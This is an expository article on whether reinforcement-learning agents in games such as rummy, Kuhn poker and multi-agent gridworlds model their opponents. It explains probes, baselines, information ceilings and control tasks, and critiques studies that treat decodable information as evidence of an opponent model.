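# Does an agent model its opponent? Testing whether decoded information about other agents is used

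## Agents, probes and three different claims

Opponent modelling, in artificial-intelligence research on games, means estimating what another player holds, intends or will do next from that player's behaviour, and choosing moves in the light of the estimate. Programmers have written such estimates into game software by hand, and have designed networks with a dedicated component for the job. A more contested idea is that a neural network can form one unprompted, when its only training signal is the reward for winning or for cooperating well. (With a partner in place of an opponent, researchers speak of partner modelling, and the questions are much the same.)

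Evidence for this idea usually comes from a probe, a small separate model that researchers train to predict some fact, such as the opponent's hidden cards, from the numbers inside the network. Accurate predictions show that the fact can be recovered from those numbers. They don't show that the network uses this information or that it amounts to an estimate of another player, though reports sometimes assume so.

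### From observation to action

The agent is the system under test. At each time step it receives an observation and produces an action. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) extends this scheme to any number of agents acting side by side. An agent's policy assigns a probability to every available action, given what the agent has perceived. In a policy network, a neural network computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions leading to reward become more likely.

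*IRumAI* (Mohan, 2026), for example, trains a network to play two-player Indian Rummy. Each player holds thirteen cards and draws and discards one per turn, trying to arrange the whole hand into sequences and sets. The network's observation is a list of 527 numbers, made up of ten rows of 52 zeros and ones, with a column for each card, and seven summary figures. The network outputs a score for each of 55 actions, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

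The network computes its output in layers. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes layer j of a standard network as computing xⱼ = σ(Wⱼxⱼ₋₁ + bⱼ). The layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by a matrix of weights Wⱼ, adds an offset bⱼ, and applies a simple non-linear function σ, most commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The intermediate results are called activations. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations change with each observation. The last layer before IRumAI's output has 256 activations.

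Rummy is partially observable, meaning that the observation leaves out part of the true situation, here the opponent's hand and the order of the deck. Evidence about the missing part arrives over time, so the agent's history (everything it has perceived and done up to the current step) matters. Mohan wrote much of this history into the observation, with one row for the cards the opponent has discarded and another for those it has picked up from the open pile.

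The alternative is to give the network a memory. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) does this in Overcooked-AI, a cooperative game in which two agents prepare and serve soup. The agent carries a hidden state hₜ of 128 activations from one step to the next, updating it with each new observation oₜ: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ). The policy π(aₜ | hₜ) then chooses the action aₜ from the hidden state. Partners differ in how fast they work at each of the two subtasks. No single observation reveals a partner's speed, so the agent can only infer it from how often the partner acts over many steps.

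### How a linear probe works

Probing came out of research on language, where it flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard definition. A researcher freezes the weights of a trained network, runs it on many inputs, and records the activations h at some layer, together with the true value of the variable of interest. In a game, the simulator supplies that value, even though the agent never receives it. The researcher then trains a second, much smaller model to predict the variable from h.

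A linear probe computes Wh + b, with one row of W for each possible value of the variable, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses this form to read an opponent's strategy or secret card out of a language model. (W and b here belong to the probe and have nothing to do with the network's own weights.)

Suppose a rival in a gridworld, a simple game on a board of squares, is heading for either a left door or a right door, and the layer has only two activations, with h = (1.5, 0.5) at this step. Let the probe's row for "left" be (1, −1) with offset 0, and its row for "right" be (−1, 1) with offset 0.5. The score for left is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, and the score for right is −1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5. Softmax gives left a probability of e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^−0.5), or about 0.82. The probe's error on this example, measured by cross-entropy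 loss, is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20, if the rival was going left, and about 1.70 if it was going right. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average error over thousands of such examples.

Probe accuracy should be measured on games the probe did not train on and compared with a baseline. If rivals go left 60% of the time, a probe that always predicts "left" is right 60% of the time without decoding anything. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) therefore reports the fraction of the possible improvement over this majority baseline that a probe achieves, (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority). A probe with 84% accuracy would score (0.84 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.6. Probes can also succeed by memorising, which researchers check for with control tasks built on random labels.

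Mon-Williams and colleagues probed for partner speed in this way. At the start of an episode, their probes did no better than one trained on random vectors, but accuracy rose as the agent gained experience with its partner. It rose most in agents that had trained with many different partners and could direct the partner to one subtask or the other. Agents without that control encoded partner speed less well than agents that had only ever met one partner, which suggests that the encoding depends on whether the information affects what the agent should do.

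Probes do not always recover an opponent's hidden information from a game-playing network. *SkyNet* (2026), a study of planning in a card game, reports that linear probes on the baseline agent explained none of the variation in the total of the opponent's hidden cards. Probes on a variant with extra training on hidden information reached an R² of 0.168, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

### Decoding, use and modelling

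A probe that recovers a rival's goal shows at least that the goal is decodable, meaning that the probe predicts it from the activations better than a stated baseline does. A stronger claim is that the goal is causally used, so that changing its encoding inside the network changes the agent's actions in the way the goal's meaning predicts. The strongest claim is that the network has an opponent model, which is an internal estimate of the other agent's hidden state or policy that comes from evidence about that agent, can be wrong, and guides more than one decision.

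These distinctions are also used outside research on games. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists talk about representation. It separates information that a system merely carries, information in a format that something downstream could read, and information that has a causal effect. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases Harding's 2023 criteria for representation in language models as requiring that the activations correlate with a property, that the model uses this information for its task, and that the activations can misrepresent the property.

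It is easy to design a gridworld where a probe could decode information that the agent has no reason to use. Suppose an agent collects coins in the left half of the board while another agent, fenced into the right half, walks to a red or a blue door. The first agent observes the whole board. After a few steps, the other agent's position reveals which door it is heading for. That position passes through the first agent's network with the rest of the observation, so a probe may well be able to decode the goal. But the first agent's reward depends only on its coins, and its best move is the same whichever door the other agent is approaching. Baker and colleagues give a similar example of a rat whose brain encodes details of the texture of a maze's walls, which make no difference to finding the food.

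This happens in trained networks too. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which a probe learned to predict a linguistic property that did not help with the network's own task. *When Does Reward Teach State?* says that a probe that "recovers the state" shows that the state is linearly recoverable "and nothing more". It tests use separately, by editing the activations and checking the action. A model can also state a strategy without acting on it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 could describe the turn-taking solution to Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, yet did not take turns when it played.

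An agent can use the information a probe decodes without having a model of its rival. Suppose a board has one food at the north edge and one at the south, and a faster rival heads for one of them. The agent can do well by going south whenever the rival is in the northern half. Rivals bound for the northern food are mostly in the northern half, so a probe for "the rival's goal" will score highly. Replacing the activation pattern for north with the pattern for south will also make the agent turn round.

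But the network encodes the rival's position, which is visible in the current observation. If a wall forces a rival heading for the southern food to detour through the north, the agent still goes south and loses the race. The detour can be inferred from the history, because the rival has just walked past the northern food without taking it. The network encoded the rival's position correctly throughout, and the researchers introduced the word "goal" when they labelled the probe's training data.

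For an opponent model to be the natural explanation, the game has to make the agent carry information about its rival from one round to the next. Suppose the rival prefers either apples or pears for a whole episode. The two foods swap places every round, and each has a gate in front of it. In the first round, the rival walks past the apple to reach the pear. In the next, the agent goes for the pear before the rival has moved, since the apple will still be there afterwards. If the agent starts too far away to reach the pear first, it shuts the gate in front of it instead. Both decisions use the same estimate, that this rival prefers pears. If the rival skipped the apple only because of an obstacle outside the agent's view, that mistaken estimate will lead the agent to make the wrong choice in both situations.

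*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that misrepresentation need not be a criterion for diagnosing representation, partly because tying the criteria to a particular task makes them less general. That may be right for representation as a whole, but requiring a capacity for error is justified for hidden goals and hidden cards. An agent that works from incomplete evidence will sometimes draw the wrong conclusion, whereas a signal that never errs is probably a copy of something visible. Errors are also informative. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that treats two different inputs as the same, and notes that this helps explain its wrong output.

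IRumAI shows how easy it is to confuse these claims. Mohan trained a linear probe to predict the opponent's hand from the network's 256 activations, using 6,000 games. The probe's thirteen highest-ranked cards included 47.2% of the opponent's hand, compared with 37.3% for a card-counting baseline that gives equal probability to every card not known to be elsewhere. The gap was narrower on AUC (0.744 against 0.710), a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mohan concludes, under the heading "Emergent Opponent Modelling", that the agent has learned to infer private information from the history of play.

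The figures support decodability. But Mohan did not alter the activations to see whether the agent's play changed, so whether the agent uses the decoded information remains an open question. Some of the probe's advantage may also come from cards that the opponent picked up in plain view, since the observation lists them.

### Three ways to win

Even when internal evidence is hard to interpret, beating a strong field does not show that an agent models its opponents. An opponent modeller forms an estimate of its opponent and plays a best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given that estimate. An agent can also win in at least two other ways. Reactive exploitation beats particular opponents through fixed responses to visible cues, without estimating who the opponent is or what it is trying to do. Equilibrium play follows a strategy from which no player gains by deviating alone,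 and it need not depend on the opponent's identity.

Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, twig, that loses to the other three. Playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each is an equilibrium. If the opponent plays twig 40% of the time and each other move 20% of the time, the equilibrium player wins 60% of rounds, draws 20% and loses 20%. A reactive player that always chooses the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one (and rock after a twig) gets the same results. So does a modeller that tallies the opponent's moves and best-responds to the tally, because rock, paper and scissors are equally good against this opponent. We therefore can't tell which of the three players is playing from the fact that it wins three times as often as it loses.

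Changing the opponent only partly helps to tell the players apart. Against an opponent that always plays rock, the equilibrium player wins only a third of rounds, but the reactive player and the modeller both win every round once they have seen a rock or two.

Rummy has the same problem. IRumAI wins 53.9% of its games against MinDistOppAgent, a search program that tracks its opponent's draws and discards. But in Mohan's own tournament, MinDistOppAgent won only 51.0% of its games against MinDistAgent, a similar program that does no tracking. Tracking the opponent seems to have helped these programs very little, so an agent could beat all of them mainly by arranging its own hand well.

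*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) separately measures the steps between watching an opponent and beating it. The steps run from the history of play to a forecast of the opponent's next action, then to a best response, the action taken and the payoff. The game is a two-choice hide-and-seek in which the seeker scores by matching the opponent's choice and the hider by avoiding it. Forecasts that give the same choice a probability of 0.51 or 0.95 lead to the same best response, so payoff can improve while the forecast stays poor.

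Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, on examples of good play that also named the opponent's strategy had a similar result. The model's payoff improved in both roles against the opponent it had trained on. On six short recorded matches, however, its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, down from 0.168 before fine-tuning but still well above the 0.052 of a constant guess. Six matches is a small sample, and the test format differed from live play.

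Readers who are told that competition has produced social reasoning in a network will expect the agent to cope with unfamiliar opponents and to carry what it inferred in one situation into the next. *Readable Minds* (2026) makes a claim of this kind about language-model agents that played long sessions of poker. It reports that agents with a persistent memory developed "sophisticated opponent models" and departed from game-theoretically optimal play to exploit particular opponents. This rules out pure equilibrium play, but a reactive exploiter would also depart from equilibrium, and it may succeed only against the opponents it was tuned to. Xie and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on final actions alone. As hider, it nearly broke even with its training opponent, scoring −1.2 points per fifty-round match. Against GPT-5.4, an opponent of a different kind, it scored −14.7, winning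 only about 35% of rounds.

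## What the visible game already reveals

Mohan's rummy probe located about ten percentage points more of the opponent's hand than card counting did. The importance of that gap depends on two scores that a researcher can work out before training any probe. The floor is the score of a predictor that uses only the visible game and has no access to the network. The ceiling is the score of an ideal observer who has seen everything the agent has seen and reasons from it without error. In some situations the two are equal, and any probe score is then uninformative.

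### Why activations cannot hold more than the history

Let Y be the fact the probe is after, say the opponent's card. Let H be the agent's history and R the activations at some layer. The network computes R from H, possibly with some internal randomness, such as the random numbers it uses to sample an action. Information theory measures what H reveals about Y by the mutual information I(Y; H), the average drop in uncertainty about Y, in bits, on learning H. The data-processing inequality states that

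I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; H).

Anyone with the history and a copy of the network can compute the activations, so anything that can be guessed from the activations can already be guessed from the history.

Training leaves general knowledge about opponents in the weights, such as that players who bet tend to hold high cards. But the weights are the same in every game, so they can't indicate which card an opponent holds in a particular game. To keep the comparison fair, the ideal observer gets the same general knowledge, meaning the rules and how the opponents in the test games play.

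The inequality only helps if H includes everything that feeds the layer. An agent without memory computes its activations from the current observation, so its ceiling is lower than the full history would suggest. Some training methods add a second network, called a critic, that receives every player's observations during training. A probe on the critic could recover the opponent's card because the critic's input contains it. The argument would also fail if the agent shared a random number generator with its opponent.

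*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applied this reasoning to BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. If no two sentences produce the same numbers, then in principle one could work back from the numbers to the sentence, so the numbers contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence did. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that measuring the amount of information in a representation teaches nothing about the representation, and urged researchers to define "ease of extraction" instead.

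They named one possible attempt at a definition, by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Its opening example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's measure the messages reveal the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would break the code, yet nobody with a real computer can use them. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family V of permitted predictors. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log f[x](y) that any predictor f in V achieves, where f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the true answer after seeing x. Usable information is the improvement over predicting without X:

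I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information and the inequality applies. If V contains only linear probes, computation can increase it, much as decrypting a message makes it useful. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that transforming the input creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use.

For example, a rival might carry a red or blue flag and start on the left or the right. With a red flag, it heads for the north goal from the left and the south goal from the right. With a blue flag, it does the opposite. The linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy on these two facts gives each goal a probability of one half every time, because neither fact alone shifts the odds. A single hidden layer can combine the facts so that a linear probe predicts the goal perfectly, even though the layer adds no information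 about the rival.

A good probe score can establish that the network has put information from the history into a readable form. But a hidden layer with random, untrained weights will often make combinations of its inputs readable too, because it mixes them in many ways. An improvement over the raw observation therefore doesn't prove that training produced the readable form.

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the information present. Others prefer simple probes, since a complex one may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the representation. Both kinds are useful for studying game-playing agents. The strongest available predictor, trained on the history, approximates the ceiling on what the history reveals when that ceiling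 can't be calculated exactly. Comparing a linear probe trained on the history with one trained on the activations measures how much more readable the network has made the information.

### Four baselines, from weakest to strongest

The weakest is the majority baseline, which can score very well if the other agent has habits.

The next baseline uses the current observation. It should include a linear probe on the raw input and something stronger, such as a small neural network or an obvious rule, because a linear probe on raw coordinates can fail at a question a child could answer from a picture of the board.

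A third baseline uses the full history and matters most for agents that carry memory from one step or hand to the next. Most strong poker programs decide each hand without reference to earlier ones, according to *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026). The agent in that paper also processes a record of every completed hand against its current opponent. Against weak opponents, the same trained agent won roughly twice as much per hand with this record as with it masked. The earlier hands evidently contained information about those opponents that the current hand did not.

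The ideal posterior, the probability of each hidden possibility given the history, is the most that the visible game can reveal. Researchers can calculate it with Bayes' rule, or estimate it by simulation, if they know how the game deals its cards and how the opponent plays. They know both if they wrote the opponent's program.

In principle, each of these baselines has at least as much information as the one before, but measured scores do not always follow that order. When Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with simple word embeddings, which ignore the rest of the sentence, BERT did better at identifying parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, its estimated advantage was −0.13 bits. The data-processing inequality rules out a true negative value here, so the shortfall came from imperfect probes trained on limited data. If a probe on activations scores slightly below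 a probe on the observation, the cause may be the same.

Subtracting the floor from the probe's score can also mislead. Consider a layer that has dropped the player's own cards and kept only an estimate of how often this opponent bluffs. A probe on that layer may do worse than a probe on the raw observation, although the layer holds exactly what the researcher is looking for. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline B to both probes:

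Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0]).

The first probe receives the baseline and the activations, and the second receives the baseline and a row of zeros in place of the activations. The difference in their performance is what the activations add to the baseline.

Hewitt and colleagues tried conditional probing on RoBERTa, a language model with twelve layers above its input layer. Ordinary probing suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the input layer fades, while what the network works out from context persists much deeper. An agent's own cards and its inferences about an opponent might well follow the same pattern. If so, the layer at which a variable is most readable helps indicate where it came from.

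### The ceiling in Kuhn poker

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), by the mathematician Harold Kuhn, completely solves one of the few games with hidden information that are small enough to calculate the ceiling by hand. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card from a three-card deck of J, Q and K. The first player can bet one more chip or pass. If the first player passes, the second can bet or pass. A player facing a bet can call by matching it, or fold and lose the chip already put in. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. There are six possible deals and five betting sequences, which make thirty plays.

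Kuhn found all the equilibria. The first player bets with J with some probability α from 0 to 1/3, bets with K with probability 3α, and never opens the betting with Q. The second player has a single equilibrium strategy. After a pass, this player always bets with K, never bets with Q, and bluffs with J one time in three.

You hold Q and face a bet. Before the bet, your opponent was equally likely to hold J or K. If you are the second player, Bayes' rule gives

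P(K | bet) = (½ × 3α) / (½ × 3α + ½ × α) = 3/4.

If you passed first and the second player then bet, the calculation is 1 / (1 + 1/3), which is also 3/4. The two results match because a call risks one chip to win three. If the opponent held J more than a quarter of the time, calling would always be profitable and the bluffs would lose money.

A probe on a network in your position therefore can't do better than 75%, the accuracy of the ideal posterior, and it can reach 75% by always answering K, the most frequent label. The bet is visible, so a probe can score 75% even if the network does nothing more than register it.

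Accuracy also doesn't show how well the probe's probabilities match the posterior. If the posterior probability of K is 0.75, a probe that gives K a probability of 0.75 has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.81 bits. A probe that gives K a probability of 0.99 is just as accurate, but its average loss is 1.67 bits, worse than the 1 bit it would get by giving K a probability of 0.5. Researchers should report the probe's cross-entropy loss beside its accuracy and check whether its probabilities follow the posterior across situations.

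A score far above 75% signals a fault in the experiment, provided the opponent really plays the equilibrium. The researcher may have recorded activations after the cards were turned over, fed the simulator's complete state to the network by mistake, or put copies of the same hand in the training and test sets. With 100 test hands, though, the standard error at 75% is about 4.3 percentage points, so a score of 80% could easily be luck. With 10,000 hands, it is about 0.43 points, and 80% would be more than eleven standard errors above the ceiling.

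Pooling all the hands leaves the probe more room. Consider a second player watching the first player's opening move. Guessing the most frequent card is right a third of the time. Looking at one's own card rules out one possibility and raises this to 50%. An observer who also uses the opening move is right with probability (1 + 3α)/2 when holding J, (1 + 2α)/2 when holding Q and (1 + α)/2 when holding K. The average is

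1/2 + α.

At α = 1/3, the ceiling is 83%. At α = 0, the first player always passes, so the pass reveals nothing and the ceiling falls to 50%. Yet the first player loses the same average of 1/18 of a chip per hand with every one of these strategies. To determine the ceiling, the researcher therefore needs the opponent's actual betting frequencies, not just the knowledge that the opponent plays an equilibrium.

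The ceiling also changes how a probe score should be normalised. *When Does Reward Teach State?* divides by 1 − majority, which treats perfect accuracy as attainable. With hidden cards, the better denominator is the ceiling minus the floor. If α = 1/3 and a probe reaches 70% accuracy, it has covered (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.83 − 0.50), or about 60%, of the distance between what one's own card reveals and what an ideal observer could infer.

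When the game is repeated, earlier hands can also help predict the opponent's card. For example, half the opponents might bet K three times as often as J, while the other half do the reverse. Both kinds bet equally often, so if you hold Q, a single bet reveals nothing about the opponent's card and the best possible accuracy is 50%. After enough hands in which both cards were shown, you can tell which kind of opponent you face, and the ceiling rises to 75%. A probe that reaches 70% in this version must be using information the agent carried over from earlier hands, so it is much better evidence of an opponent model than a probe that reaches 75% against a single known opponent.

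*Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) gives an exact equilibrium for Kuhn poker with any deck of three or more cards, so researchers can make the game more complex and still calculate the ceiling.

### Three agents and three landmarks

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) was the early study that addressed the question most directly, but it lacked a strong baseline. It used a cooperative task in which three agents move around a plane containing three landmarks. The reward favours having one agent near each landmark and penalises collisions. The agents have to settle who goes where without exchanging messages.

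Each agent observes fourteen numbers: its own velocity and position (four), and the positions relative to itself of the three landmarks (six) and the other two agents (four). A network with two hidden layers of 128 activations turns these into an acceleration. The training method, MADDPG, gives a critic access to all the agents' observations and actions, but each agent acts only on its own fourteen numbers.

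After 100,000 training episodes, Matiisen and colleagues froze the agents and recorded 4,000 more episodes of 25 steps each. For each step, they trained a separate linear readout to predict, from one agent's activations, which landmark each of the other agents would occupy at the end. They trained the same kind of readout on the raw observation and on the network's output.

The readout from hidden layer 1 was right 50–70% of the time, against 33% for chance. It was above chance at the first step and improved during the episode. Readouts from the observation and from hidden layer 2 were less accurate, and the readout from the output did no better than random noise. Matiisen and colleagues concluded that the agents learn to model one another's intentions. An extended journal version, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), reports 55–80% from layer 1 and reaches the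 same conclusion.

The comparison with the observation was supposed to show that the network had done something substantial, but the observation baseline was low because the probes were weak. The observation already contained the answer. Finding the landmark closest to another agent requires comparing distances, and the squared distance from an agent at position a to a landmark at position l is |l|² − 2 l·a + |a|². The last term is the same for every landmark, but the first two involve squares and products of coordinates, and a linear readout can only take weighted sums of coordinates. The journal version notes that a linear decoder cannot represent this distance function.

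A rule that names the landmark nearest to each agent would have been a much stronger baseline. By the last step, an agent that has covered a landmark is standing beside it, so the rule should be right almost every time, while the layer 1 readout still falls well short of 100%. The journal version suggests that above-chance accuracy at the first step may also come from assuming that each agent goes to its closest landmark. It also gives a sensible reason for the readout's shortfall, which is that an agent only needs to work out whether its own landmark will be free, not which other agent goes where.

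The agents also have no memory. The journal version calls the task fully observable, but the fourteen numbers don't include the other agents' velocities. So at any step, the network has no record of which way a partner is moving or where it came from, and it must compute whatever the readout decodes from everyone's current position. The result supports the claim that layer 1 makes some facts about the layout easier to read, but it can't show that the agent has an opponent model.

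A separate problem is that agents trained with the standard method developed favourite landmarks. In one training run, the three agents covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes. Among those episodes, agent 1 finished at landmark 1 in 74%, agent 2 at landmark 2 in 75%, and agent 3 at landmark 3 in 99%. Always guessing each agent's favourite would be right about 83% of the time on average, which is higher than every score from the main readout.

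Matiisen and colleagues noticed this bias, so for the main readout they used agents trained with a "shuffle" scheme. It randomises the order of the agents in every episode, so an agent can't rely on, say, the second pair of coordinates always belonging to the partner that likes landmark 2. This removed most of the bias, though in the journal version they suspect that some preferences survived.

They then tested the agents with new partners, replacing two of the three with simple programs that each go straight to a fixed landmark. They called these programs "Sheldon" agents, after a television character who insists on his own spot on the couch. The remaining agent had to take the only free landmark. The table shows the results for the same training run as above. The first figure in each cell is how often the agent ended at that landmark with its usual partners, in episodes where all three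 landmarks were covered. The second is how often the team covered all three when that landmark was the only one left for the agent.

| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 74% / 65% | 25% / 42% | 1% / 3% |
| Agent 2 | 25% / 28% | 75% / 75% | 0% / 2% |
| Agent 3 | 1% / 5% | 0% / 2% | 99% / 78% |

Agent 3 succeeded 78% of the time when its favourite landmark was free and almost never otherwise. It behaves as though it had a fixed destination, which worked in training because its partners had learned to avoid landmark 3. Agents that divide up the landmarks this way don't need to infer each other's intentions.

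The 50–70% readout came from agents with shuffled training, while the worst failures came from agents with standard training. The two findings therefore don't show that the same agents encode their partners' goals but fail to use them with strangers. Over five training runs, standard agents covered all the landmarks in 55% of episodes with their usual partners and 31% with the fixed ones, where the rate varied enormously depending on which landmark was free. Shuffled agents did so in 43% and 40%, so the agents behind the main readout coped about equally well with both kinds of partner. Since the fixed partners head straight for their landmarks, an agent can cope with them by reacting to their positions.

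### A poker transformer and its own cards

Poker seems a better place to look for beliefs about others, because the current observation doesn't determine the opponent's cards. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a network with the architecture of the language model GPT-2 on more than two million synthetic hands of six-player Texas Hold'em, written in a standard text notation. The network was trained to fill in hidden symbols in these records, and it doesn't play poker or receive winnings.

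Kamel and colleagues then probed the activations for player one's equity, an estimate of the chance that a hand will win, computed by simulating many ways the rest of the deal could go. They masked every player's private cards except player one's. A two-layer probe predicted equity with a correlation of 0.59, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The encoding was strongest in the first few layers and weakened after that. In an appendix, they describe the relevant hidden quantity as a belief about the other players' cards and argue that training on poker records pushes the network to maintain such a belief.

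Equity is a poor label for such a belief. The simplest equity simulations deal the opponents random cards, so the result depends on the player's own cards, the shared cards and the number of opponents, but not on how anyone has bet. In Kuhn poker, for example, J wins 0% of the time against a random card, Q 50% and K 100%, so a probe could predict equity perfectly by reading only the player's own card. Once an equilibrium opponent has bet, the true chance that Q wins falls to 25%, but a label that ignores betting stays at 50%.

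The fading of the decoded information with depth supports the same conclusion. Player one's cards are part of the input, and in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, the information that faded with depth was the kind already available in the input. An inference from several rounds of betting would more plausibly form in later layers. Kamel and colleagues attribute the fading to compression, with deeper layers keeping whatever helps to predict the next symbol. That is possible, but a belief about hidden hands should help to predict what the players holding them will do, so it would be odd for the network to discard it.

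The other probes by Kamel and colleagues don't settle the matter. A linear probe identified player one's hand rank (a pair, three of a kind and so on) about 80% of the time and a two-layer probe about 98%, but hand rank follows from the visible cards. Probes also identified a player's masked action about 80% of the time. This comes closer to predicting other players, though some actions can be inferred from their place in the record, such as players showing their cards at the end of a hand. Kamel and colleagues report no baseline trained on the raw cards and betting for any of these probes.

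The missing comparison would be easy to make. The hands came from programs written for the study, each with randomly chosen settings for bluffing, calling and raising, so one could estimate the posterior over an opponent's cards by simulation. One could then keep player one's cards and the table cards fixed, vary the betting, and see whether the decoded value moves with the posterior. Until someone does this, the best reading of the 0.59 is that the network encodes how good player one's own hand is.

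### When the label means something else

A probe can also mislead because the label doesn't mean what its name suggests. Matiisen and colleagues labelled each agent's intention with the landmark where it finished. Suppose an agent heads for landmark 1 for ten steps, finds a partner there and goes to landmark 2 instead. The label would be "landmark 2" from the first step, so a probe would be marked wrong for recovering the agent's original plan and right for predicting that the partner would reach landmark 1 first. Scripted partners avoid this problem because the researcher assigns their goals in advance. Matiisen and colleagues had such partners in their fixed-landmark programs, but they used them to measure how often the team covered the landmarks and did not probe the agent's activations in those games.

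A subtler problem is that the tested agent's own plan gives information about its partners' plans. Whenever the three agents finish at three different landmarks, knowing where one of them will go rules out that landmark for the others, just as holding Q rules out one card in Kuhn poker. A network that encodes only its own destination would therefore allow a probe to predict a partner's destination 50% of the time. Fifty per cent is the lower end of the range that Matiisen and colleagues reported for layer 1, and they found that an agent's own destination was generally easier to decode than anyone else's. Some of what looked like intention reading could therefore be the probe inferring a partner's destination from the agent's own. Conditional probing can correct for this by adding the agent's own final landmark to the baseline B and counting only what the activations add beyond it.

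Shared parameters make the agent's plan and its partner's still harder to separate. When all the agents run copies of one network, a feature that encodes "what this network would do from that position" will predict a partner's behaviour very well. A probe trained in such games can't distinguish an estimate of the partner from the agent's own policy applied to the partner's position. Sharing parameters also hurts play. Agents with a shared network covered all three landmarks in only 33% of episodes together, but in 38% with the fixed-landmark partners. The journal version attributes this to similar preferences, which lead copies of the same network to compete for the same spot.

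Researchers can separate the two by training the probe on games between copies of the agent, then testing it, without retraining, on games with a partner from an independent training run or a scripted partner that plays differently. A probe that reads the agent's own policy will keep predicting what a copy would do, so its accuracy will fall wherever the new partner does something else.

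## Checking the probe itself

A probe is also a trained model, and with enough parameters and examples it can learn a rule that the agent's network never computed. Suppose one layer of the network encodes only which of 64 squares a rival stands on. A large probe can learn from its training labels which goal rivals on each square usually reach. It will then predict goals well, even though the layer supplied only the square.

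A baseline trained on the visible game detects this only if it learns such tables as well as the probe does. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) directly measured how much probes can learn by themselves by giving them a task with randomly drawn answers.

### Random labels for words

They studied ELMo, a language model that represents each word of a sentence by a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. The real task was to name each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from those numbers. They built the control task like this:

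1. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags coming up as often as they do in real text.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If the draw makes "the" a plural noun, it is a plural noun everywhere.
3. Train a second probe, of the same kind as the original, to predict the random tags from the same activations.
4. Subtract the scores: selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

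The control task assigns each word a random tag, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and using the tag it learned for that word in training. The best attainable score is the share of test words that also occur in the training text, plus the share that do not but are guessed correctly.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
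| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe beats the linear one by a tenth of a point on real tags and by more than 21 points on random ones. Its 97.3% on real tags may still come from grammar that ELMo encodes, but we can't tell from the score, because the same probe does nearly as well on random tags, which have nothing to do with grammar. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely lowers accuracy on real tags but lowers it by 12 points on random ones. Dropout, which switches off a random part of the probe during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes, but it didn't help, and the 1,000-unit probe's selectivity was 4.1 with it. The linear probe can memorise a lot too, since it got 71.2% of the random tags right.

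### Random labels for game states

A game has no words, so the researcher must choose a substitute, and the obvious one is the board position. The researcher assigns each distinct position a random goal, which stays the same whenever that position recurs. If a probe predicts rivals' real goals well and these random goals badly, it is probably not relying on memorised positions.

The control only works if positions recur between training and test. With two equally common goals, a perfect memoriser scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% if 90% of the test positions also occurred in training. If only 10% did, it scores 55%, and you can't infer the probe's capacity from a low control score. In a game with many pieces, it is better to base the control label on something coarser than the full position, such as the rival's square, and to report the attainable score beside the actual one.

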